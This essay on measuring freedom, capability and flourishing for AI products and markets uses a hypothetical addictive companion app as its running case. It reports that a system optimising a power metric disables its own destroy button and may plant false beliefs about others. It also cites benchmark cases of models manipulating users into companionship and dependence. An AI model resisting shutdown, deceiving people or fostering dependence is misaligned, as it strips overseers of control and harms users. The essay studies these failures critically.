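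Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive", and the theorem is most useful for showing which condition to give up. Foster weakened the second and third conditions and found that this hardly helps, because the remaining rankings all count options up to some maximum and ignore any beyond it. The problem is the first condition, which does not allow for one option being better than another or for two options being almost the same.

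One reply, from Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, is to measure how much the options differ instead of counting them. A second companion app would then add very little. This suits digital markets, where a developer can quickly produce fifty versions of a product. But it requires a way to measure difference, and it might still give a high score to a choice between two different ways of being humiliated.

Sen replies that a measure of freedom should take into account how good the options are. In one version, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if each option in B can be paired with a separate option in A that is at least as good. Economists more often judge a set only by its best option, which Foster calls the indirect utility approach. Both versions need a ranking of the options, and if that ranking comes from the person's preferences, the measure relies on preferences again. For example,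 if an attached user prefers the app to her friends, the indirect utility approach rates having only the app as highly as having both the app and her friends.

Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, uses all the preferences that a person might turn out to have. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if, by each of those preferences, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. Foster gives the example of Kamala, who wants a film with dancing on some nights and a film with fighting on others. Whichever mood she is in, a choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting is better for her than a choice between two films that mix both. The power metric that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose for AI systems relies on a similar idea, since it scores people's ability to reach many possible goals.

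This approach doesn't require choosing between the app user's £5 preference and her £40 one. Her friends still add to her freedom as long as one preference on the list ranks an evening with them above an evening with the app, and her earlier preference does.

The ranking has gaps because different preferences may favour different sets. Kenneth Arrow suggested filling them by giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option in each set. Suppose the app's user values an evening with the app at 4 if she is attached to it and 1 if she is not, and an evening with friends at 3 in both cases. If the probability that she is attached is p, the app alone is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), and the app together with her friends is worth 4p + 3(1 − p). Having her friends therefore adds 2(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 1. A developer could make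 the loss of her friends look harmless on Arrow's measure by making the app more reliably addictive.

Foster's ranking is not affected by this because it ignores probabilities, but someone must still decide which preferences belong on the list. If the list includes every conceivable preference, the ranking can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other, a fault Fumagalli found in Sugden's opportunity standard. If the list includes only an attached user's present preference, the ranking again implies that she loses nothing when her friends stop calling.

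## Capability as a formal objective for AI systems and markets

Foster's effective freedom can rank some sets of options but does not give a score. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a score that an AI system could calculate and try to raise. For each item on a long list of things a person might want, the system would estimate how likely she would be to get it if she tried.

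Heitzig and Potham's proposal doesn't require the AI system to find out what a person actually wants. They doubt that a system can reliably infer her goals from her behaviour, as other proposals have it do, because goals change and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Leaving her actual goals out of the score also removes one incentive to manufacture preferences, because the system can't raise the score by making her want whatever is easiest to supply.

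### Power in bits

The calculation starts with a model that predicts, for each possible goal, what a person would do if she had that goal. The model accounts for her mistakes, her habits and her beliefs about what others will do. A goal is any set of states of the world that would count as success, such as being with friends on Friday evening.

Her capability for a goal, C, is the discounted probability that she would reach it. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor below 1. Her individual power combines these capabilities:

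power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Capability is measured in bits, and someone who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has one bit. Because the measure is logarithmic, bits from independent areas of life add up. For example, four guaranteed options for work and four for the evening give 16 combinations, or 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

The exponent can be any number above 1, which ensures that a choice between two certain outcomes scores higher than a choice between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for reasons of symmetry. A person who fully controls which of four outcomes happens has 2 bits. If each outcome instead happens with probability 1/4 whatever she does, an exponent of 2 gives log₂ (4 × 1/16) = −2 bits.

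Suppose the companion app's user has four possible goals. She is already achieving one, which is chatting with the app at home. The others are seeing her friends, going to an evening class and cancelling the app for good. If she would certainly manage any of these by trying, and we ignore discounting, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she is so attached to the app that she would follow through only half the time, her power is log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.81 bits. She might be willing to pay £40 a month for the app in both cases.

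To combine the scores of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

total = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people)

where ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each score −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is −log₂ (1/16 + 1) = −0.09, although the two still have 4 bits between them.

ξ can be any value above 0, including 1. The discount factor must be strictly below 1, so the undiscounted figures are a limiting case. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the three other goals one step away, the user's 2 bits become 1.98.

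A higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people who start with one bit each can offset the loss of someone's last bit, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains to only one other person, and extending it to gains to a million app users would take a ξ of about 20.

Adding a person always lowers the total. It is 2 for one person with 2 bits, and about −18 for a million people with 2 bits each. The total can therefore be used to compare policies for a fixed population, but not to compare a large country with a small one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics would arise at large scale.

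### How an AI system might act on the score

The full objective also covers future power, with penalties for unevenness over time and for uncertainty. The AI system chooses higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one, because the score will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

In simple models, this leads to some sensible behaviour. If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the system asks for confirmation once before acting. It also limits the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus.

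That limit still allows long menus, though. Suppose a person would pick the option she wants 83% of the time from a menu of five. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, she should get a menu of 19, even though she would then pick the option she wants only 53% of the time. The longer menu raises her power from 1.8 to 2.4 bits, but most people would probably prefer the shorter one.

More worryingly, in most versions of the model, the system lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It does this even though destroying the system is one of the person's possible goals. A companion app with this objective might therefore make itself hard to delete, because deletion would end its contribution to the user's empowerment.

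Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system might sometimes give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped them coordinate and reach more of their goals.

### Which goals go on the list

The metric counts every goal equally. Suppose the app's user becomes unable to see her friends, attend the class or cancel, so that her power falls to 0 bits. The developer then lets her dress the companion in any of 15 new outfits, and the list has a goal for each. Her power is now log₂ 16 = 4 bits, twice what it was before she lost the other options.

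Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list can distort the score because it may divide some goals much more finely than others. One fix they suggest is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal. The score then depends on how finely the AI system's model divides the world. For example, a model that records every outfit a person wears may not record whether a friendship is going well.

Another option is to weight goals by how likely the person is to have them. This would make the outfits count for less, but it would also make the measure depend on actual preferences again. If the weights came from observing an attached user, seeing friends would get little weight, which is the same problem as with Arrow's probabilities.

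The score is just as sensitive to the model of behaviour. A developer who wrongly assumed that the user could leave whenever she liked would report 2 bits instead of 0.81, and no one could detect the mistake from the formula alone.

Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) provides some small examples and simulations. It compares the metric with an older one, empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, regardless of what she wants.

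In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One interface lets her flip seven switches unrelated to any of her goals, and another lets her reach whichever goal she likes. Empowerment is 9 bits for the switches and about 3.7 bits for the useful interface. Heitzig and Potham's metric correctly ranks the useful interface higher, but only because the list of goals doesn't include the switches.

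Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose monitoring real products by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. Suppose there are four possible goals and each session achieves exactly one of them, so the chance rate is 25%. If users achieve their intended goal 90% of the time, what happens in a session carries at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about that goal. If they succeed 25% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

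A regulator could calculate this from a product's logs, but someone would have to label what each user was trying to do, and the original metric was designed not to need that information. The regulator would also have to check that users succeed more often than chance, because an interface that reliably gave people the wrong thing would also score above zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures would be a safe objective on its own, and they warn that a system maximising Heitzig and Potham's metric could game the choice of goals.

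### Minimums and life plans

A stricter test would treat the 15 outfits as trivial. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build such a test on Sen's formal model. They start with the capability set and add a minimum level for each basic capability on a list such as Nussbaum's ten. They also represent the person's considered values, meaning how well each life would serve the goals that make up her idea of a good life. They keep these values separate from passing preferences, such as a sudden desire for one option.

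An AI system's effect on someone is then permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- It leaves her at least one life that is above the minimum for every basic capability.
- For each of the best lives previously open to her, it leaves one that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

A life is "best" here if no other available life is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. There may be many such lives, because London and Heidari do not assume that career and family, say, can be measured on a single scale.

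Something that only adds options, such as a speaker that plays music on command, is a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit must improve her access to basic capabilities or help her pursue her life plans. By this test, the new outfits would be a weak benefit at best, and the app would fail the first condition if it left her unable to have an adequate social life.

The test for life plans is extremely strict. An AI system fails the test if it unavoidably sets back any of a person's goals, even slightly, however much it advances the others. For example, a scheduling system that doubled a mother's pay but left her with slightly less time for her children would be impermissible if she valued both and could not buy the time back. Few large economic changes would pass if the test were applied to everyone they affect.

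London and Heidari also treat a person's considered values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. This is a serious gap for a product that builds attachment. If the app's user came to believe, on reflection, that human friends were not worth the trouble, the result of the test for life plans would depend on which values the regulator used. The minimums do not depend on her values, so they would still protect her friendships.

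Heitzig and Potham object that this approach requires an AI system to understand a great deal about what things mean to people, and that a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. The objection is fair if the test is to be built into software, but London and Heidari instead offer it as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. A regulator assessing a finished product would have to say which capabilities matter, but that seems less of a drawback than counting outfits.

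### Testing capabilities in one domain

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, show what such an assessment can look like for tools that answer questions about sexual and reproductive health. They selected eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities and worked out what each would mean in practice. Practical reason, for example, includes being able to make an informed decision about contraception.

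Twelve people each researched one question, such as whether birth control causes depression, using a scripted health chatbot, Google Search and ChatGPT running an older model. They had up to ten minutes with each tool, then assessed how it affected the relevant capabilities and took part in an interview.

The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's separate sources let some participants judge the information for themselves, but others found them too much work. ChatGPT's confident answers persuaded one participant not to ask for sources, while a more sceptical one asked for statistics, received links and wanted to check them. Gender also mattered for one non-binary participant, who used the list of sources to find organisations that explicitly supported people like them.

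With twelve participants and three people per question, the study cannot show how common any of these effects are. Zhong and colleagues also did not follow up to see what people did with the information. The framework gives a detailed account of who gained and lost which capabilities, but no score for ranking the tools.

The interviews are still relevant to the more mathematical approaches. Heitzig and Potham's metric requires a model of what people would do with a tool, and a model of an average user would not have captured the difference between the participant who trusted ChatGPT's tone and the one who wanted to check its links.

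### Autonomy in a market

Perrier brings capability-like freedom into the theory of markets. In the version of *Post-AGI Economies* on the first welfare theorem, a person's welfare is

W(x, r, s)

where x is the goods she consumes, r is her autonomy-related rights and s is the state of institutions, such as rules on liability and manipulation. Some rights have a price, while others are assigned to people or protected by institutions. The right to leave the companion app with all her records could be any of these.

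Perrier proves that a market outcome is Pareto efficient if seven conditions hold. Rights that are not for sale also count towards welfare, but Perrier holds them fixed when comparing outcomes.

| Condition | How demanding it is |
|---|---|
| The rules settle whose welfare counts before trade begins | Easy for humans, but contested for AI systems |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection | Very demanding, since new products keep creating new rights to settle |
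| AI agents choose what is best for the people they act for, or a priced correction makes them do so | Demanding, because someone must measure the gap |
| Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation | Fails for the companion app in an unregulated market |
| Every exchange has priced information about origin, quality, liability and alignment | Very demanding when AI can produce convincing fakes |
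| Nobody can influence prices, and people choose what is best for them | Fails if the developer can charge attached users more, and assumes that choices track welfare |
| Small changes in circumstances change welfare only slightly, and people always want a little more of something that has a price | Mild and standard in economics |

The proof applies the classical argument to larger bundles. Suppose another feasible outcome made someone better off and nobody worse off. The person who gained could not have afforded her new bundle at market prices, or she would have chosen it already. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least as much as the old one. The new outcome would therefore cost more in total than the market outcome, which is impossible because the market outcome has the highest total value of any feasible outcome.

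If one of the conditions fails, the outcome could still be efficient, but this proof no longer guarantees it. The theorem shows why healthy sales of the companion app do not establish that its users are better off. It does not determine whether they gained £360 million or lost £60 million, because Perrier does not specify how W should weigh goods against rights.

Perrier gives an upper limit on the harm from imperfect AI agents. Suppose a shopping agent overrates the bundle it buys by 3 units of its owner's welfare and underrates the best affordable bundle by 1. Its owner can lose at most 3 + 1 = 4 units of welfare compared with buying the best bundle. An auditor could use this limit only after measuring the agent's objective and the owner's welfare on the same scale.

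Perrier suggests a corrective charge on manipulation, based on its effect on the other person's welfare. The charge would give the developer a reason to stop building attachment, but a tax authority would have to know how much harm the attachment did before it could set the rate. Neither the £5 nor the £40 figure measures that harm, so the authority would need some other measure of welfare.

The theorem also compares only outcomes under the same institutions. A market could be efficient under a law that gives users no right to take their records when they leave, even if another law would benefit everyone. This is a major limitation for a regulator, whose job is to choose between such laws.

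*Post-AGI Economies*, the sister paper on the second welfare theorem, describes a different problem with altered preferences. A government announces a plan to redistribute money and rights, makes the transfers and then lets people trade. If someone changes people's preferences after the transfers but before the trade, the plan can fail even though everyone can still afford what the government intended for them. Suppose the government gives the app's user £10 a month, expecting her to spend it on bus fares to see her friends. If the app then makes her more attached to it, she may spend the money on her subscription instead.

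Perrier treats a change of preference as harmless, rather than as manipulation, if it comes from public information or the person's own "admissible" learning, or if she would still choose what the plan intended for her. This distinction is sensible, but the word "admissible" is too vague to settle whether the change that took the app's user from £5 to £40 was manipulation.

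## Objective lists and the measurement of flourishing

Perrier needs a standard for judging whether a change in someone's preferences was manipulation, and the change itself must not alter that standard. Objective-list theories offer one. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, defines them as theories on which some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and manipulated. If manipulation is on the list, an app that manipulates its user is bad for her in that respect, even if she is now eager to pay £40 a month for it.

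One of Parfit's cases against adding up satisfied desires closely resembles the case of the app. Someone injects you with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, and promises you a lifetime's supply. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you satisfy it at once. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the injection has made your life go better, because satisfying thousands of strong desires outweighs frustrating your weaker wish not to be an addict. Parfit rejects this conclusion, and few people would accept it.

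One repair is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before and after the injection, the addict would prefer a life without the drug, so the theory now implies that taking it is bad for him. But this works only because the drug does not change how he sees his life as a whole, and a companion app might change how its user sees hers. If, after a year, she considers her whole life and prefers the app to having more friends, her earlier and later global preferences conflict, as Paul's did when he considered becoming a banker. For such conflicts, Parfit suggests comparing how glad the person would be about each option once she had chosen it, which would favour whichever product makes its customers gladdest that they bought it.

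Even fully informed global preferences can seem a poor guide to welfare. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit supposes that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. Anyone who thinks that counting grass is not the best life for this man is judging his welfare by something besides his preferences.

### What is good for people, and why

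Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why those things are good for them. Similarly, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while the divine command theory holds that acts are wrong because God forbids them. The desire theory is explanatory, since it holds that things are good for a person because she desires them but doesn't list those things.

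Objective-list theories are enumerative, meaning that they list what is good for people. Fletcher argues that hedonism is enumerative too, because its list contains only pleasure. Hedonism implies that pleasure benefits even an ascetic who avoids it for fear of corrupting his soul. A regulator who relies on experienced utility has therefore already accepted that something can be good for people whether or not they want it.

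A desire theory and an objective-list theory can agree about what is good for people and still disagree about why. Deception is bad for people on a desire theory because they don't want it, whereas on an objective-list theory they have reason not to want it because it is bad for them. The difference matters when someone can change what people want. If an app made its user stop minding deception, the desire theory would imply that deceiving her had become harmless.

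The legal philosopher John Finnis named seven basic goods, which *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes as the starting points of all practical deliberation. The table compares them with Fletcher's list and with those in Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) and Reichlin's *The Desirability of the Good* (2025). Nussbaum's ten central capabilities overlap with all four lists, but they are things people should be able to have, whereas the goods on the lists make a life go well only once a person has them.

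| Author | Goods on the list |
|---|---|
| Finnis | life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Rice | loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure |
| Reichlin | friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, health |

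Perfectionism tries to explain such a list. Broadly, the word covers any theory that names objective goods, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a narrower sense, in which those goods come from human nature. Thomas Hurka's version is the best known. As Gilabert explains in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Hurka sees people as living beings with certain physical capacities and with theoretical and practical rationality. In his view, a good life develops these capacities, which would explain why knowledge and achievement are good for people. Prinzing argues in *Explanatory perfectionism* that perfectionism is best understood as this kind of deeper explanation, and that even a hedonist could accept it.

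On this view, it matters whether people do their own thinking. If an AI system writes a student's essay, she gets the essay she wanted without exercising any of her capacities. It is hard to decide which capacities should count. Human nature also includes trivial and unpleasant traits, so Hurka limits the theory to properties that are essential to humans as living things. Other perfectionists choose differently, and a philosopher who picks capacities because they yield a sensible list is using the list to support the theory of human nature, when the theory was meant to support the list.

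### Is the list arbitrary?

Finnis thinks nobody can prove that a basic good is good, because any proof would have to start from something more basic. Yet his own list has changed. According to *Vignettes of insight*, he now treats play and beauty as part of knowledge and "excellence in performance". Critics of objective lists would ask what makes the new list better than the old one.

Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere". A hedonist can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and a desire theorist can't say much about why satisfied desires are. Rice adds that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with a single good, so demanding one feature that all the goods share assumes that pluralism is false. These replies show that the other theories have the same problem, but they don't help decide whether religion, for example, belongs on the list.

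Fletcher proposes a test for what belongs on the list. Suppose two people have identical amounts of every listed good, and one of them then gets something extra. If she now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list. If adding more of a listed good makes no difference, that good may not belong there. This evidence is provisional, because the apparent gain might come from something already on the list. Fletcher leaves out knowledge for this reason. When knowledge seems to benefit someone, he thinks the benefit actually comes from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue.

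Reichlin wants something firmer than intuitions about imaginary people, and proposes that a good must meet five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing can come to see that it benefits them.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

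Revenge fails the third condition because its satisfaction soon fades. Health meets the fifth especially clearly, since most people hardly think about it until they fall ill.

A companion app could meet several of these conditions. Its user welcomed something she had barely wanted, and she would miss it badly. If most people came to want a companion, the app would meet the first condition too. The third condition is the main obstacle, since the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues soon lost much of their extra appeal. A future companion whose appeal lasted might meet all five. Reichlin could answer that desirability rests on basic features of human nature, but that would raise again the question of which features count.

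Arbitrariness is a smaller problem for a regulator than for a philosopher. All four lists include some form of close relationship, so evidence that the app damages friendships would count against it on any of them. Three lists include knowledge and three include achievement, though only Rice's and Reichlin's include both. The lack of weights and disputes about religion or virtue matter more when someone wants an overall score. Fletcher leaves open how much each good contributes and leaves the bad things in life for separate treatment.

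### Goods that leave a person cold

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Fletcher quotes, objected to "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", meaning one that might fail to engage the person at all. Philosophers use the term "resonance requirement" for the idea that something is good for a person only if it engages them to some degree. The requirement is persuasive when applied to a list of social roles, because such a list could count a man as doing well as a soldier even if he hated every day of it.

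Fletcher meets the requirement by choosing goods that already involve the person's attitudes. Nobody can have a friend without some affection, or achieve something without aiming at it. But Fletcher does not think these things are good because the person wants them. His view therefore avoids a problem for desire theories, which imply that too many things benefit us. In Parfit's example, you meet a sick stranger, hope he recovers and never hear of him again. On an unrestricted desire theory, his recovery makes your life go better.

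Reichlin doubts that Fletcher's reply is enough, because someone can drift into a friendship and care about the friend without ever having wanted friendship. Reichlin argues instead that most people who try the goods on the list come to value them, as shy people often do once persuaded to make friends. A few may never do so, and he accepts that they will feel alienated. Rice rejects the requirement outright and holds that something can benefit people who have no positive attitude towards it. Health seems to support Rice, since a working liver benefits people who never think about it.

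A hybrid view accepts both the list and the requirement that a person want what is on it. Parfit ends by suggesting that what is good for someone is to have knowledge, mutual love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. Either one without the other might have little or no value. This explains why hedonists and objective-list theorists could each find the other's view so obviously incomplete.

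Hybrid views also make welfare depend on attitudes, including manufactured ones. Suppose that an evening with friends is worth 3 units to the app's user if she wants to be there. The app then makes her indifferent to her friends, though she still sees them. The evening is still worth 3 on a pure list that counts time with friends, but it is now worth 0 on the hybrid view. If her friends later stop calling and the evenings end, her welfare falls by 3 units per evening on the pure list but falls no further on the hybrid view.

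The hybrid view does limit what a developer can gain by manufacturing a preference. Making the user want a new outfit for her companion adds nothing to her welfare unless outfits are on the list. This view can also detect her fall from 3 to 0, as long as someone measured her welfare before the app changed her. A regulator who arrived later would find that she neither has nor wants friends, and would conclude that getting them back would not help her unless she also started wanting them.

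The hybrid view is probably the more plausible account of how well someone's life is going, but the pure list is safer for judging a product that can change what people value. A regulator using the pure list must be willing to say that a contented recluse is missing something.

### Asking people whether they flourish

Population surveys turn such lists into numbers. In 2017, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defined flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Measuring a life well lived*. He chose five domains that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. A longer version adds financial and material stability, which helps people keep the other five. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, set out what the questions cover:

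| Domain | What the two questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy one usually feels |
| Mental and physical health | a rating of each |
| Meaning and purpose | whether one's activities are worthwhile; whether one understands one's purpose |
| Character and virtue | acting to promote good in all circumstances; giving up happiness now for more later |
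| Close social relationships | contentment with them; whether they are as satisfying as one would want |
| Financial and material stability | worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

People answer each of the 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers can average the answers. If the app's user lowered both her answers on relationships from 7 to 5 and changed nothing else, her average would fall by 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 points.

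One of those two questions asks her to compare her relationships with what she would want from them. If the app taught her to want less from her friends, she could truthfully raise her answer again without seeing any more of them. The domain comes from an objective list, but her answer still depends partly on her preferences. The questions on character have a different weakness, since people who are sure they always promote good sometimes misjudge whether they do.

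The largest survey of this kind is the Global Flourishing Study, which is designed to survey the same people every year for five years. Its first wave, conducted mostly in 2023, covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, including Argentina, Tanzania, Japan and the United States. It did not include Finland, which ranks first in life satisfaction. The polling company Gallup collects the data from nationally representative samples. Mainland China joined in 2024, according to *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries*, and the last wave is due in 2027. The Human Flourishing Program (2025) at Harvard released the first wave in February 2024 and the second in April 2025.

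In *The things that money can't buy*, Laine Perfas (2026) reported the latest results on 2 December. Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland had the highest overall flourishing, and Japan and Turkey the lowest. Richer countries tend to score higher on life evaluation and financial security, but lower than middle-income countries on relationships, meaning and concern for others. A government that tracked only life satisfaction could miss much of this.

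Within the countries in the study, people who are more financially secure tend to report more meaning. The opposite pattern appears only when researchers compare countries, which also differ in religion, family life and much else, so the study does not show that getting richer makes life less meaningful. VanderWeele suggests that the leading countries benefit from strong communities and frequent attendance at religious services, but told Laine Perfas that some of this was speculation. Because the study follows the same people over time, researchers can now start to examine what comes before a change in flourishing, which gives them better evidence than a single survey would.

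*Demographic variation in charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* states that all its survey answers are self-reports, so the data are subjective even though the list is objective in the philosophical sense. Part of Japan's low position, for example, could reflect a greater reluctance among Japanese respondents to give high scores. An evaluator could supplement the answers with medical records, tests of knowledge and diaries of time spent with friends. A change in attitude would distort these less easily, though a diary wouldn't show the quality of the friendships.

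### Scoring AI models

Population surveys provide little information about any single AI product, so some researchers test the models directly. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues developed for the technology company Gloo, uses 1,229 questions. Some have a correct answer, and others ask for free-text advice on realistic situations. AI judges with expert personas mark this advice, and can mark financial advice for its effect on character or meaning as well as for its financial sense. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and models scored lowest on faith, character and meaning.

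Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate dimension to VanderWeele's six domains, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not a principal part of it. Because the benchmark combines dimensions with a geometric mean, one weak dimension pulls the total down. If a model scored 75 on each of the first six dimensions and 30 on faith, including faith would lower its overall score from 75 to about 66. A follow-up, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), scores models against an explicitly Christian account. The follow-up is at least open about whose list it uses, and it shows that a model's score depends on who wrote the list as well as on how the model behaves.

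*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a user to reflect on her reasoning, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as encouraging her to use the model excessively. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, so testing ten models took 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

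An AI model plays the user for up to six turns. It follows a plan to pressure the tested model at set points, for example by mentioning a deadline or rejecting an earlier answer. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The judge isn't shown the plan or told whether the metric counts the behaviour as good or bad.

On average, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. Scores varied much more between models for avoiding undesirable behaviour (29.8% to 68.4%) than for showing desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%). The gap between the two averages doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder, because the two sets of metrics test different things. The average for undesirable behaviour also depends heavily on two sources, a Stanford list of harms and a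 benchmark on children's safety, which supply 183 of its 349 metrics.

Models did worst at supporting users' own learning. They showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of these conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it supplied the whole essay, "ready to paste in", though it later refused to invent citations. The model did well by the student's immediate preferences, but ImpactBench counts its help as a failure because it replaced the work the student was supposed to learn from.

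Models also had trouble with companionship. Each metric covered 60 conversations across the ten models, and on the metric for messages that invite the user to come back or keep talking, one conversation passed (1.7%). When a simulated user felt that her sister didn't listen, Gemini 3.7 Flash told her that it offered a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

### How far to trust the judge

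The judge assessed the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also recruited 19 outside experts to review a sample, and the judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, which means agreement was two thirds of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement.

The experts often disagreed. On the four metrics that several of them reviewed, pairs gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model had supported learning step by step. Supporting learning, the models' weakest area, is therefore also one where experts find it hard to say what good behaviour is. This is understandable, since a student may need to struggle with an essay, while an accountant who asks for a spreadsheet formula usually just needs the formula.

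Some metrics may also be faulty. The experts considered the examples an adequate test of the metric in 20 of their 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and found them inadequate in three. No model passed a single conversation on one set of seven metrics about AI systems intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that this result needs an audit before anyone attributes it to the models.

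A further concern is that GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models tested. It came second, behind another OpenAI model. The judge only decides whether a behaviour occurred, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general quality mark would. Still, repeating the test with a judge from another company would be an easy way to check for bias.

### From a model's behaviour to people's lives

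ImpactBench measures what models do in conversations with simulated people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that passing a test of supporting users' agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent. Six-turn conversations are also too short for a user to become dependent or lose a skill. The simulated users apply deliberate pressure, so the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary users would see the same behaviour. A finished product may also behave differently from the bare model because of its instructions, memory and safeguards.

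Behaviour that looks harmful may also have effects that a score would not predict. The warmer chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested increased attachment but left people as emotionally healthy as the colder ones did. To find out how well the scores predict such effects, researchers could randomly assign people to high- and low-scoring models and track their friendships, skills and well-being for several months. Until someone does this, a regulator can use the scores to decide which models to investigate first, but not to estimate how much harm a model has done.

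Total harm also depends on how many people use a model. If each user has one conversation a day, a model that fails in 10% of conversations and has 100 million users will fail 10 million times a day, while one that fails in half of its conversations but has a million users will fail 500,000 times. The model that scores as safer on a benchmark could do more harm overall, or more good, depending on what its users would have done without it.

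Neither benchmark measures AI's effects on the economy as a whole. Hilliard and colleagues explicitly exclude job losses and market disruption. ImpactBench includes metrics on careers and finance, but these assess a model's advice about jobs, not its effect on employment. A model could score well on them by giving a translator excellent advice on finding work, even if other customers were using the same model to replace her.

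## Combining several dimensions with weights, floors and dashboards

A translator who loses customers to an AI model but gets excellent career advice from it is worse off in one respect and better off in another. A standard with several dimensions needs a way to handle such conflicts. It can report each dimension separately on a dashboard, add the dimensions up with weights, or set floors, which are minimum levels that must be met regardless of gains in other dimensions.

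Suppose we score two hypothetical economies from 0 to 10 on life satisfaction and on agency, meaning people's control over the decisions that shape their lives. In economy A, AI systems run nearly everything and people are content, so it scores 8 for life satisfaction and 4 for agency. Economy B scores 6 for life satisfaction and 7 for agency.

| Method | Economy A | Economy B | Better economy |
|---|---|---|---|
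| Dashboard | 8 and 4 | 6 and 7 | no verdict |
| Equal weights | 6.0 | 6.5 | B |
| 70% life satisfaction, 30% agency | 6.8 | 6.3 | A |
| Floor of 5 on agency | fails | passes | B, under any weights |

A is 2 points ahead on life satisfaction and B is 3 points ahead on agency, so they tie when life satisfaction has a weight of 60%, and B leads at any lower weight. People who would give life satisfaction 30% and people who would give it 55% can therefore agree on B. Publishing the break-even weight is often more useful than a single total.

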